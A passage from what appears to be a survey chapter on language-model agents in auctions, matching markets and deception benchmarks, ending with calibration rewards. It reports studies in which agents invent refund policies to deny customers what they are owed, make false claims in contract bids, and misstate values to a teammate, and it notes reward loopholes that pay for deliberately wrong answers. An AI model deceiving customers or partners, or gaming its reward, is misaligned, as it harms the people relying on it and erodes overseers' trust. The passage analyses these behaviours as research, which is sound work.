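Suppose a bidder values the item at 30. In a sealed second-price auction, bidding 30 earns zero at worst, while bidding 25 earns almost 30 at best, if the rivals bid next to nothing. The honest bid is still at least as good against any particular set of rival bids, but the bidder has to compare the two bids case by case to see this. In the clock auction, when the price is 20, leaving earns zero for certain, and staying with a plan to leave at 30 earns zero at worst. Once the price reaches 30, staying can't earn more than leaving. At both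 prices, the bidder can choose without considering what its rivals might do.

Zhu and colleagues ran both formats with four models. The table shows the average difference in dollars between bid and value. For the clock auction, the bid is the price at which the bidder left.

| Model | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
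| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

Claude's sealed bids were about 2.0 away from its value on average, whether above or below. They look closer than that here because its overbids and underbids partly cancel.

A clock auction ends before the winner leaves, so an experimenter can measure only the losers' exits exactly. Losers have lower values, so if errors are proportional to value, measuring only losers would reduce the measured errors by about a quarter. GPT-4o and Gemma improved by much more than that.

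It is less clear why the clock helps a language model. It may make the safe choice easier to see, as the theory suggests. Another possible reason is that the model only decides whether to stay, so it never submits a bid that it could lower to leave a profit margin. Claude left at nearly the right price even when its plan didn't state the rule of staying while the price is below the value. It was off by 0.43 on average in those cases, compared with 0.27 when the plan did state the rule. The format therefore seems to help even when the model doesn't state the strategy.

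Asking models to imagine a clock auction, without running one, has given mixed results. Shah and colleagues told models to treat a sealed bid as the price at which they would leave such an auction. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku then bid more truthfully, but Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose bids were already close to truthful, did not. Zhu and colleagues found that a similar description helped Gemma and harmed Gemini, with no reliable effect on average.

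### How the wording changes the bids

Zhu and colleagues also kept the sealed second-price auction and added different text to its instructions. Errors here are the average distance, in dollars, between the bid and the bidder's value, across the same four models.

| Added text | Error without it | Error with it |
|---|---|---|
| The bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | 3.20 | 1.95 |
| A description of what happens if you win and if you lose | 3.20 | 1.29 |
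| Consider the worst case for each bid | 3.24 | 3.07 |
| Consider what the other players will do | 3.16 | 3.93 |

The first two texts gave the models a useful fact about the rule, and bids improved. The others were only instructions to think more. Thinking about rivals doesn't help a bidder in a strategyproof auction, and here it made bids worse. The evidence for the two improvements is moderate. Each is statistically significant as one of four planned comparisons, but narrowly misses significance after a correction for all twenty texts in the study.

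The models' explanations were a poor guide to their bids. When the instructions asked for worst cases, the share of plans that discussed them rose from 2% to 43%, yet bids hardly changed. The sentence about winning and paying improved bids, but none of the 600 plans the models wrote after reading it repeated its point. Someone testing an agent should therefore score its bids and treat its stated reasoning as a separate measurement.

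More capable models have almost no errors left to correct. Under the ordinary description, bids by GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed from the bidders' values by only 0.03 on average. (Most of the models Dube tested likewise found the best bid in a first-price auction.) But an equivalent description raised Claude Sonnet 5's average error from zero to 8.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.12 to 2.24. In that description, the highest bid by anyone else sets a bidder's "price to win", and a bidder who bids more wins and pays this price. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected.

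Claude Sonnet 5 had mistaken the auction for a first-price one. In 145 plans, most written under this description, it correctly derived the equilibrium for a first-price auction and bid accordingly. A designer who tested it with only the usual wording would have concluded that it always bids its value.

### Five ways to match applicants to places

In a matching market, an applicant reports a ranking instead of a number. Suppose three schools have one place each. Ana and Ben like school X best, then Y, then Z. Cal likes Y best, then X, then Z. School X gives Ana top priority, and school Y gives Ben priority over Cal.

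- *Boston rule.* Applicants apply to their first choices, and schools fill their places permanently before considering second choices. Ben loses X to Ana, finds that Y has already taken Cal, and ends up at Z. If he falsely ranks Y first, he gets Y.
- *Deferred acceptance.* Schools hold applicants only provisionally. When X rejects Ben, he applies to Y and displaces Cal, so he gets Y with an honest ranking. This rule is strategyproof for applicants.
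- *Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance.* Under deferred acceptance, an applicant can displace someone from a school and later lose the place anyway. The adjusted rule finds such cases, removes that school from the applicant's list and runs the procedure again. Applicants can get better places, but a false ranking sometimes pays.
- *Random serial dictatorship.* Applicants take turns in a random order, and each gets its favourite among the places left. This is strategyproof.
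- *Top trading cycles.* Each applicant points to its favourite remaining school, and each school points to its highest-priority remaining applicant. Applicants in a closed loop get the schools they point to. If Ana has priority at Ben's favourite school and he has priority at hers, they swap. This is also strategyproof.

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested all five mechanisms with GPT-5.2, with its reasoning mode off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five applicants competed for five places. The researchers used five sets of preferences and described the market as jobs, high schools or nurseries, running 100 trials for each combination. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which makes profitable lies easier to find. The researchers counted a ranking as truthful only if it matched the agent's true preferences exactly.

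| Rule | Strategyproof | Truthful models | Truthful people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | No | 87% | about 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | mostly 70–90% (Gemini) | 56–96% |
| Boston | No | lowest of the five | mostly strategic |

The human comparison is strongest in the first two rows, where Hoshino and colleagues used instructions and two sets of preferences from an earlier experiment by Cerrone and others. The rates in those rows refer to those two sets. The other human figures come from experiments with different instructions.

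People were more truthful under the efficiency-adjusted rule than under deferred acceptance, although only the latter is strategyproof. The models were more truthful under deferred acceptance, as theory would predict. But theory doesn't explain the results for top trading cycles, which is also strategyproof. Gemini was generally less truthful under it than under the efficiency-adjusted rule, while GPT-5.2 was generally more truthful. GPT-5.2 also misreported more often when the same market was described as a job market.

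Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the models may not have fully understood the more complicated procedures, or may have reasoned too elaborately about them. The models may also have remembered some of the right answers, since they named mechanisms and dominant strategies in their reasoning that the instructions hadn't given. Results for famous mechanisms may therefore overstate how truthfully the same model would report under a new one, where a designer can't count on that knowledge.

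### Which false rankings paid

Under the Boston rule, many of the false rankings seem to have worked. Hoshino and colleagues compared each agent's place with the one it would have had if everyone had been honest. The fifth applicant often misreported in one set of preferences, and the first and fourth often did in another. These applicants usually got a place they liked at least as much as the one they would have had in the honest outcome. Under the efficiency-adjusted rule, false rankings often left applicants worse off, even with the two sets of preferences in which an applicant can gain by lying.

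This comparison doesn't quite measure the misreport gain, because it changes everyone's report at once. An applicant may have got a better place because a rival's false ranking left it free. The right comparison would restore one applicant's true ranking and keep the other four rankings as submitted. It would need no new answers from the models, because a program can rerun the matching. Until then, the Boston results are good evidence that models change their reports when a rule rewards it, but they don't establish how often a false ranking helped the applicant who submitted it.

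Explanation affects how often models make mistakes under deferred acceptance, as it does in auctions. In a smaller market with four students, the older models tested by Zhu and colleagues put 4.2% of pairs of schools in the wrong order, or about one pair in every four rankings. Telling them that a rejection only sends an applicant to its next choice reduced the error rate to 0.2%. Asking them to think one step ahead about rejections raised the rate to 7.8%.

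### Errors made by the experimenters' software

Some apparent misreports come from the software that processes the answers. Zhu and colleagues report that their clock-auction records listed bidders in the order they dropped out, but they wrote an early version of their program for a fixed order. The program matched exit prices to the wrong values, which made the more capable models' errors look about ten times as large as they were. In the clock auctions run by Shah and colleagues, GPT-5-mini described the best strategy instead of answering at each price. The researchers recorded no bids for it, but a less careful program might have counted these answers as failures.

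Zhu and colleagues tested a step-by-step version of deferred acceptance that is obviously strategyproof under the school priorities they chose. It asks an applicant whether a particular school is its favourite among those left. Comparing the recorded rankings with the true ones gave an error of zero for all four models. This comparison can miss mistakes, because an applicant who accepts the first school offered leaves no pair of schools to compare. When the researchers checked the individual answers and choices instead, they found that Claude 3.5 Haiku had made 16 errors in 194 decisions and Gemma 3 in 210. GPT-4o and Gemini had made none.

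How truthful a model appears also depends on how its bids are scored. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 trials of a strategyproof sealed-bid auction with each of two models. One model bid its exact value in all 30 trials, and the other did so in only one. Yet the second model's bids were usually close to its value, and the item always went to the bidder who valued it most. An exact-match score gives the same score to a bid of 33.90 on a value of 34 as to a bid of 17. It can reveal that a model misunderstands the rule, but the average distance between bid and value is a better guide to the harm.

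Thirty trials is also a small sample. A model that bids truthfully 90% of the time would still have about a 4% chance of doing so in all 30. Nearly identical prompts can also produce repeated answers, which makes the effective sample smaller. About 40% of the sealed-bid plans collected by Zhu and colleagues were exact duplicates. Albayaydh and Zhao also report a parsing problem in their separate negotiation experiment. After they corrected it, free-form negotiation succeeded about 97% of the time, and the gap between the conditions was much smaller than it first appeared.

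### Truthful reports and willingness to deceive

In the strategyproof auctions, a false bid could only cost the bidder money, so the errors there are better evidence of poor comprehension than of dishonesty. Truthful bids are also weak evidence of honesty, because the instructions told agents to maximise their profit, and even an unscrupulous agent that understood the rules would have bid its value.

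The false rankings under the Boston rule come closer to deception because they could benefit the applicant. But, as with bids to a fixed auction rule, a false ranking deceives nobody if only a matching program reads it. The agents may have treated the ranking as a move in a game, much as people treat a low opening bid. The same agents might or might not tell a client something false.

Understanding the rules better can make an agent less truthful when lying benefits it. An agent that reports honestly under deferred acceptance because it has worked out that honesty is its best strategy will use the same ability to find a lie that gets it a better match under the Boston rule. A designer who moves such an agent from a strategyproof auction to a sales task can't assume it will stay truthful. To test whether it does, an experimenter needs a task in which the listener can come to believe something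 false and a false statement earns the agent more than the truth.

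## Testing whether agents deceive when a false statement pays

A customer service agent can save its employer money by making a false statement. Suppose a shop's policy entitles a customer to a card refund, but the shop would rather give store credit. If the agent says card refunds aren't available and the customer believes it, the shop keeps the cash. But the agent may have misread the policy, so a count of false statements doesn't measure deception.

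### Telling a lie from an error

An experimenter can separate lies from errors by putting the same agent through the same case under four conditions.

- *Knowledge check.* Show the agent the policy and the customer's record, with no customer present, and ask what the customer is owed. If the agent gets this wrong, leave the case out.
- *Honest control.* Let the agent talk to the customer, with an instruction to follow the policy accurately. Nothing rewards a false claim here, so any that appear are errors or habits.
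- *Incentive.* Change only the private instruction, so that it now gives the agent a reason to avoid the refund. Don't mention lying.
- *Instruction.* Tell the agent to deny the refund and invent a reason.

Deception is *emergent* if it appears under the incentive alone and *instructed* if the prompt orders it. If an agent makes false claims in 30% of conversations under the incentive and in 28% of control conversations, the incentive explains almost none of them. If the control rate is 1%, the incentive explains nearly all. The fourth condition helps to interpret a low rate. If an agent rarely lies under the incentive but lies readily when told to, the low rate isn't due to an inability to deceive.

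*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) applies this procedure to 18 models in a test called KnownLieBench. Its 112 cases cover eight kinds of service, including airline refunds, security deposits and debt collection. Laws or retailers' published policies determine the correct answer in each case. The customer is owed the remedy in 64 cases. The other 48, where the customer is not owed it, are used to detect agents that pass the knowledge check by always answering yes. The researchers report knowledge results for 16 of the models, which answered correctly in at least 89% of the cases where the remedy was owed and at least 87% of those where it was not.

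In each conversation, the agent has up to ten turns and must finish with an action, such as issuing a card refund or store credit. GPT-4o mini plays the customer and can look up the policy. GPT-5.1 then judges the transcript without seeing the agent's private instructions. A false claim counts only if the judge can quote it from the agent's words.

### Calculating the rates

The *deception rate* gives each of the eight domains equal weight:

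deception rate = average over domains of (conversations with a lie / conversations scored).

Two more rates describe what happens to the lies:

- detection rate = lies the customer detects / all lies
- success rate = lies that succeed / all lies

A lie succeeds if the customer doesn't detect it and the agent withholds what it owes. (In debt collection, where the agent seeks money the customer doesn't owe, a lie succeeds if it goes undetected.)

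For example, suppose an agent lies in four of the eight retail refund cases and nowhere else. Its deception rate is 50% in that domain and 0% in the other seven, which averages to 6.25%. If the customer detects one of the four lies, the detection rate is 25%. If the agent issues the refund anyway after another of the lies, only two lies succeed, and the success rate is 50%. If the agent had also failed the knowledge check in two of the refund cases where it didn't lie, those two would be excluded, leaving six cases in that domain, and the deception rate would rise to 8.3%.

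### What the models did

The table shows deception rates for seven of the models, averaged over three levels of customer trust.

| Model | Honest control | Incentive | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 36.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 12.5% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.5% | 37.5% | 85.9% |
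| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.1% | 53.1% | 86.4% |

Every reported control rate was 2.1% or lower, so the incentive accounts for nearly all the false claims by the models that lied often. The incentive did not increase Claude Sonnet 5's rate of false claims. A test that used only the instruction would have put MiniMax-M2.7 level with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although without the instruction one rarely lied for the company and the other did so in half its conversations.

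Most of the lies were invented rules. In one conversation, Llama-3.1-8B told a customer closing an account that the policy offered store credit in such cases. It did not, and the customer never found out. In the seven domains other than debt collection, 82% to 96% of lies involved a false policy.

Differences of a few points between models mean little because the measured rates of lying depend on the judge. Human annotators who checked a sample rejected 9% of the lies identified by the judge, GPT-5.1. Replacing GPT-5.1 with Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the rates for three open models by about 7 points on average and by up to 16. Neither problem could explain a gap between 0% and 53%. GPT-5.5 told no lies in about 192 scored conversations, but its true rate on such cases could be as high as about 1.6%, or somewhat higher because the same cases recur at each trust level.

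### What the knowledge check leaves open

The check covers only whether the customer is entitled to the remedy. An agent can pass it and still misstate a fee or a deadline that it was never asked about. In a third of the conversations with an emergent lie, the agent told the customer about the remedy at some point. Leaving out such conversations lowers the average emergent rate from 21.9% to 14.7% for the 15 models with stored transcripts, and the instructed rate from 63.3% to 52.1%. The models stay in roughly the same order.

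The incentive was also strong. In the refund cases, the agent's private note contained an order to avoid a cash refund "by any means available to you in the conversation". An honest agent will rarely manage that with a customer who knows the policy. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often these models would lie if refunds merely lowered their performance score.

An agent that knew the answer before the conversation might also have lost track of it under pressure. Asking the question again in private, with the incentive still in place, would test this. The researchers instead asked two models 16 short yes-or-no questions and used a method that translates a model's internal activity into likely words. When told to deny eligibility, Qwen3.5-27B still showed different activity for eligible and ineligible customers just before it answered. This suggests that it hadn't lost the information,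 but the questions were separate from the benchmark's conversations.

Concealment, such as recommending store credit and never mentioning the card refund, doesn't count towards the deception rate. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had almost identical deception rates, but among customers who started out suspicious, trust rose by 0.49 with Claude and by 0.04 with GPT-5.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulated customer gains trust fastest when the agent discloses the remedy and loses trust after challenging a claim, so GPT-5.5 may have disclosed less or been challenged more often.

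### Suspicious and trusting customers

The researchers set the customer's initial trust level at 0.2, 0.5 or 0.85. A more trusting customer is less likely to check what the agent says. The next table covers the 11 models that lied in at least 20% of cases under the incentive when trust was low.

| | Low trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive: deception rate | 38% | 38% |
| Incentive: lies detected | 72% | 32% |
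| Incentive: lies that succeeded | 18% | 58% |
| Instruction: deception rate | 91% | 91% |
| Instruction: lies detected | 95% | 57% |
| Instruction: lies that succeeded | 5% | 43% |

The agents lied about as often to suspicious customers as to trusting ones, even though a lie was three times as likely to succeed with a trusting customer. The agents couldn't see a customer's trust level and had to infer it from the conversation. Multiplying each model's deception rate by its success rate gives the share of cases in which a lie worked. Under the incentive, this share averaged about 7% with suspicious customers and 21% with trusting ones. Under the instruction, it averaged 5% and 39%. Compared with the incentive, the instruction more than doubled the number of lies told to suspicious customers but did not increase the number that worked.

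These figures describe a simulated customer with a fixed rule for trust. Real customers may check more or less often, and some can't look up the policy at all.

### Training for the company's outcome

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* also tested whether training could change the deception rate. The researchers sampled conversations from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, and trained it towards either the company's preferred outcome or what the customer was owed. Some versions learned from the best-scoring conversations, some from pairs of better and worse ones, and some by reinforcement learning. The score was based on either the agent's final action or the judge's verdict on whether it had lied.

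The untrained model lied in about half of the conversations under the incentive. Training in the company's favour changed this as follows.

| Method and source of score | Change in deception rate, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Best conversations, final action | +1 | −8 to +9 |
| Pairs, final action | 0 | −8 to +8 |
| Best conversations, judge's verdict | +5 | −4 to +13 |
| Pairs, judge's verdict | +8 | −1 to +15 |
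| Reinforcement learning, final action | +2 | −6 to +10 |

None of these is a clear increase, but the intervals are consistent with increases of 8 to 15 points. The training was also light, and only 10% of the sampled conversations reached the company's outcome, so the model had few successes to learn from. By contrast, 49% reached the customer's outcome, and training on the best of those lowered the deception rate by 11 points (interval 3 to 18).

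Some training instead changed how often the lies worked. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on the best conversations according to the judge's verdict, the success rate rose from 41% to 77%. It rose to 76% when the same method favoured honesty, so the direction of the reward probably didn't cause the increase. The model may have picked up a more convincing style from the conversations. The evidence is weak because the interval for each increase runs from 11 percentage points to more than 60. Four of the study's 30 such comparisons on Llama had intervals that excluded zero, and chance alone would produce one or two.

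The researchers measured those success rates in honest-control conversations, so Llama must have made some false claims with no incentive to do so. In the training experiment, it passed only about 70% of the knowledge checks. The researchers don't report a control rate for Llama or one other model. More of Llama's false claims could be errors, so its 48% deception rate in the main test is less certain than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 53%.

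### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

Ying and colleagues studied the bidding agents described earlier, which revise their instructions after each session. They reached a much stronger conclusion, arguing that competition reliably pushes such agents towards deception. In their *Bidding Arena*, two agents compete for a client's contract in 50 scenarios. In one, the client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs 21 days and $3,500, while the other needs 10 days and $6,500. Neither can truthfully promise to meet both limits, and the client sees only what the bidders say.

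GPT-4o played the client and audited the bids by comparing each statement with the bidder's true profile. The table shows the results before and after one revision, with no reference to deception in the instructions.

| Model | Sessions won | Sessions with a false claim | False claims per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 3.6 → 3.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 3.0 → 3.4 |
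| Kimi-K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 3.5 → 3.8 |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 3.5 → 3.9 |
| Grok-4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 3.3 → 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 3.1 → 3.5 |

The agents were already making false claims in 84% to 94% of sessions before they revised anything. The instruction to persuade the client and a profile that didn't meet the client's needs were enough to produce these claims. Revision therefore can't have started the behaviour, though it may have reinforced it.

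It is also unclear whether the false claims won the contracts. On average, wins rose from 6% to 37%, while the number of false claims rose by only about 10%. In a separate condition, Ying and colleagues told agents they were allowed to misrepresent themselves. Before any revision, those agents made false claims in 94% of sessions, the same share as the revised agents in the table, but won only 7%. The revised agents may have told better lies, as Ying and colleagues believe, or written better proposals in other respects. A direct test would be to correct the false claims in a winning proposal and ask the client to choose again.

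Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. The client was instructed to name one of the two bidders, so the bidders' win rates should add up to 100%. Before revision, they add up to 12% at most, so the client usually chose nobody. Each of these sessions had a single turn, so the share of turns with a false claim should equal the share of sessions with one, but Ying and colleagues report 36% to 64% for turns and 84% to 94% for sessions.

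Using GPT-4o both as the client and to label deceptive turns is a smaller problem. In a sample of 50 sessions, human experts agreed with 96% of its choices as client, and their labels of deceptive turns closely matched its own. But the agents faced a single client that never learned from its mistakes and never found out whether the website arrived on time. A lie that succeeds under those conditions might not work a second time on a client that had learned from the first.

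The arena had no honest control. Each agent had its true profile in its prompt, so ignorance is unlikely to explain most of the false claims. When the researchers asked agents to assess their own behaviour, those with a neutral or honesty-favouring revision admitted every deception that the auditor had found. This is some evidence that they knew they were deceiving, but it would be stronger if more sessions had been honest. Nearly every session contained a lie, so an agent that always confessed would be right almost every time.

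### Whether deception is evolutionarily stable

Ying and colleagues call deception an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, which roughly means that once almost everyone uses it, a rare newcomer with a different strategy does worse. To test this, an experimenter would put a few honest bidders among many deceptive ones and let the more successful strategies spread over many generations. If the claim is right, the honest bidders would die out. If they multiplied instead, for example because they won 60% of their contests against deceptive bidders, deception would not be stable. Ying and colleagues stopped after one revision and report no test of this kind.

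Ying and colleagues compare honesty and deception most closely in a smaller experiment with three models and ten scenarios, where agents' strategies could be revised to favour either one. Agents steered towards honesty often won, and Gemini won every contest. The agents then used their revised strategies in nine new scenarios. Qwen won 67% of its contests when guided towards honesty, while Qwen and Gemini won all of theirs when guided towards deception. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception carries over to new tasks better than honesty does.

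However, the honesty-guided agents were still dishonest. The advice for revising their instructions said not to lie, but the revised instructions still permitted misrepresentation. Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session after this revision, compared with about 3.7 after a neutral one. Kimi made 5.5 after a revision that encouraged deception. The experiment therefore compares several kinds of deceptive bidder and doesn't show how an honest one would have done.

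### Why the two studies seem to disagree

In KnownLieBench, training for the company's outcome didn't clearly increase lying, whereas Ying and colleagues found that competition made agents more deceptive. The measured changes are closer than the conclusions. The share of sessions with a false claim rose by 4 to 8 percentage points in the Bidding Arena, and the deception rate rose by 0 to 8 points in KnownLieBench. All six bidding models moved in the same direction, which is unlikely to be chance. But most of them had little room to rise further, and their increases are no larger than those the KnownLieBench researchers treated as inconclusive. (El and Zou, who trained models to win over an audience, also found mostly small increases.)

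Three differences in design could still matter. The client in the arena had no way to check a claim, while the customer in KnownLieBench detected about 70% of the untrained Llama's lies. Lying in KnownLieBench was therefore less likely to produce the outcome the company wanted, which weakened the incentive to learn it. The arena's bidding agents also rewrote their own instructions after seeing what their rivals had said, which can change behaviour more abruptly than light fine-tuning. Finally, the arena used large commercial and open models, while most of the training in KnownLieBench was done on one small model.

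An experimenter could separate these explanations by letting the arena's client check one claim per session and measuring whether revised agents still lied as much. Letting customer-service agents rewrite their own instructions would test the second explanation.

### A relay that misstates values to its partner

Agents can also mislead a partner when they share a goal. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) simulated two drones exploring a grid of cells, each worth between −1 and 2 points. One drone, the relay, saw the whole map and told its partner what the target cells were worth. The partner chose a cell first, relying only on the relay's message, and the relay then chose from the rest. Both drones had to maximise the team's score first and their own second.

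In one round, the relay reported these values:

| Cell | True value | Reported value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | −1 | −1 |

The partner chose A and scored 1, leaving the relay with B, which scored 2. With honest reports, the partner would have taken B and the relay A. The lie therefore gained the relay one point without changing the team's total of 3. This happened in all four rounds of the run, and the relay finished with 8 points to its partner's 4.

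Over eight runs, the relay misstated 72 of 128 values, or 56%, ranging from 37.5% to 75% per run. It most often reported a 2 as a 1 or a 1 as a 2. Swapping the best two cells in every round would alone make half of the values false, which is close to the overall rate. But some false values did not benefit the relay. In the last round of the same run, it reported a cell worth −1 as worth 1, which could have lost the team points if the partner had chosen it.

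The relay received the true values together with the targets, and the pattern of errors favoured it, so carelessness is unlikely to explain most of them. But Huang and colleagues describe no control runs in which the relay had only the team's score to maximise. If it still misstated half the values in such runs, its own payoff couldn't be the reason. The result also depends on the second objective the designers wrote, which, together with the order of choice, made a false report the relay's best move.

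### Declared attacks in a sustainability game

Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, compared what agents announced with what they did next. Twenty agents, all running on GPT-5 mini, built up industry and armies while drawing on a shared natural resource. If the resource ran out, everyone lost. Each agent could attack one neighbour per turn and could announce its next attack in advance. The researchers counted three kinds of false announcement:

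- a *bluff*, in which the agent threatens an attack and doesn't carry it out
- a *diversion*, in which it names one target and attacks another
- a *backstab*, in which it promises peace and then attacks

Agents broke 44% of their announcements when their instructions did not mention lying and 65% when the instructions permitted it. Most of the increase came from diversions, which doubled from 17% to 34%. Backstabs stayed at or below about 2%.

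The agents believed, wrongly, that they could replenish the shared resource. In a further experiment, with lying permitted, the researchers told some groups how much of the resource was left. They ran each condition five times at each of two starting levels of the resource. Bhandary and colleagues write in their introduction that this information reduced lying, but in their results the rate stayed between 65% and 70%. Only the form of the lies changed, with fewer diversions and more bluffs. The same rate of lying can do different amounts of harm, because a neighbour who prepares for an attack that never comes loses less than one who is attacked without warning.

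The 44% probably overstates how often the agents lied. An agent might sincerely plan to attack a neighbour, then sensibly call off the attack because the neighbour has doubled its army. The researchers' method counts this as a bluff. The rise to 65% is better evidence of deliberate false statements, since permission to lie doesn't directly change anyone's circumstances. But there were also more attacks when lying was permitted, which gave agents more reasons to change their plans. To count the lies, an experimenter would have to ask each agent privately for its plan when it makes its announcement.

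## Choosing and checking a remedy

A designer who finds a profitable misreport has to change the rules, the agents or the checks. Some remedies suit only one setting. Examples are a bidding algorithm that barely rewards false declarations, a median that limits the effect of exaggerated preferences, a clock auction that makes the honest choice easier to see, and fine-tuning towards honest conversations. Other remedies apply more widely, and the choice among them depends on what the designer can verify. If the truth comes out later, the designer can base the payment on it. If checking every report would take too many resources, the designer can check some and punish the false ones. If there is nothing to check against, the designer can only compare reports with each other.

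### Paying for accurate probabilities

Suppose a model gives an answer and states the probability q that it is right, and the designer later learns whether it was. A *proper scoring rule* is a payment for stated probabilities whose expected value is highest when the stated probability is the believed one. The best-known example uses the Brier score, which is the squared error. It pays

1 − (q − c)²,

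where c is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

A model that believes its answer has a 70% chance of being right earns 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79 on average by stating 0.7. If it states 1, it earns 1 when it is right and nothing when it is wrong, or 0.70 on average. For any belief p, the expected payment is

1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

The model controls only the last term, which is zero when it states its belief. But the penalty for a small exaggeration is small. A model that states 0.8 when it believes 0.7 loses 0.01.

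Some penalties for error lack this property. If the payment were 1 minus the absolute difference between q and c, the same model would earn 0.58 by stating 0.7 and 0.70 by stating 1. The usual training reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, ignores the stated probability. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that models trained with this reward will be overconfident.

A developer usually wants good answers as well as honest probabilities. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add the two rewards together:

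reward = c − (q − c)².

A model that states its true chance of success p earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. This rises with p, so the model also earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The logarithmic score is also proper, but combining it with a correctness reward can favor deliberately wrong answers. It adds ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. A model with an even chance of being right then earns at best 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, but it can earn 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a probability of 0. The deliberately wrong answer earns more than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success is below about 65%. Damani and colleagues show that any bounded proper score can avoid this problem if the reward for correctness is large enough.

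The Brier score can also reward deliberately wrong answers if the developer gives it too much weight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) writes the reward with a weight of α on correctness and 1 − α on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual success. For any given answer, honest confidence earns the most whenever α is below 1. But if α is 0.2, an answer with an even chance of being right, stated honestly, earns 0.70 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated probability of 0 earns 0.80. The model can't gain by answering wrongly on purpose if α is at least ½. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies a wider family of rewards and reports "confidence reward hacking" on practical datasets, so developers should check for such loopholes before training.

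### What calibration training achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They compared their reward with the ordinary reward for correctness.

| | Untrained | Correctness reward | Combined reward |
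|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA, calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Six other datasets, accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Six other datasets, calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by stated confidence. A model that is right 63% of the time and always claims certainty has an error of 0.37, the same as the figure for the correctness reward. The combined reward nearly eliminated the error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar datasets it roughly halved the error to 0.21, which is still large.

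A low calibration error doesn't show that a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. If the model gave every answer a confidence of 62.1%, its accuracy on HotpotQA, it would have no calibration error, but a reader would learn nothing about any particular answer. Its average squared error would be about 0.235. The trained model's was 0.21, so its varying confidence added a little information. Given one right and one wrong answer, it was more confident in the right one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

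*SanSi* (2026) applies a related reward to a model that chooses among fixed options. The model samples an option according to its stated probabilities, then earns 1 minus the option's probability if the option is right and loses that probability if it is wrong. Across three training runs, the calibration error was 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064, compared with 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 for ordinary supervised training. Accuracy was about the same, at 71.6% to 71.7% with this reward and 71.3% to 72.6% with supervised training.

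This reward relies on how the model learns. The standard update treats each reward as a fixed number, so on average it moves the probabilities in the direction that improves the Brier score. But an agent that understood the formula could choose its probabilities to maximise the reward. If it believed the first of two options had a probability of 0.7, it would state 0.6, because that gives an average reward of 0.02, while stating 0.7 gives zero. A designer should therefore not offer this reward to an agent that can plan its report around the formula.

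If the right answer to every training question is known, *Narrow Decision Models* recommends scoring the stated probabilities directly, which has the same optimum as reinforcement learning and less random variation. Reinforcement learning is needed when the designer sees only the result of the option chosen. For instance, sending a message to one department shows whether that department was right, but if it was wrong, the designer doesn't learn which one was right.

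Scoring rules fail if the agent gains more from influencing the listener than it loses in score by misreporting. In the opening example, exaggerating from 0.7 to 1 lowers the model's expected score by 0.09. If a confident answer makes a sale more likely, and that is worth 0.1 to the model, it does better by exaggerating. The designer has to scale up the score until the loss from exaggerating outweighs such gains. A suitable test is to give the agent questions from a new subject, with and without something to sell, and compare its stated probabilities with how often it is right.

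### Auditing some of the reports

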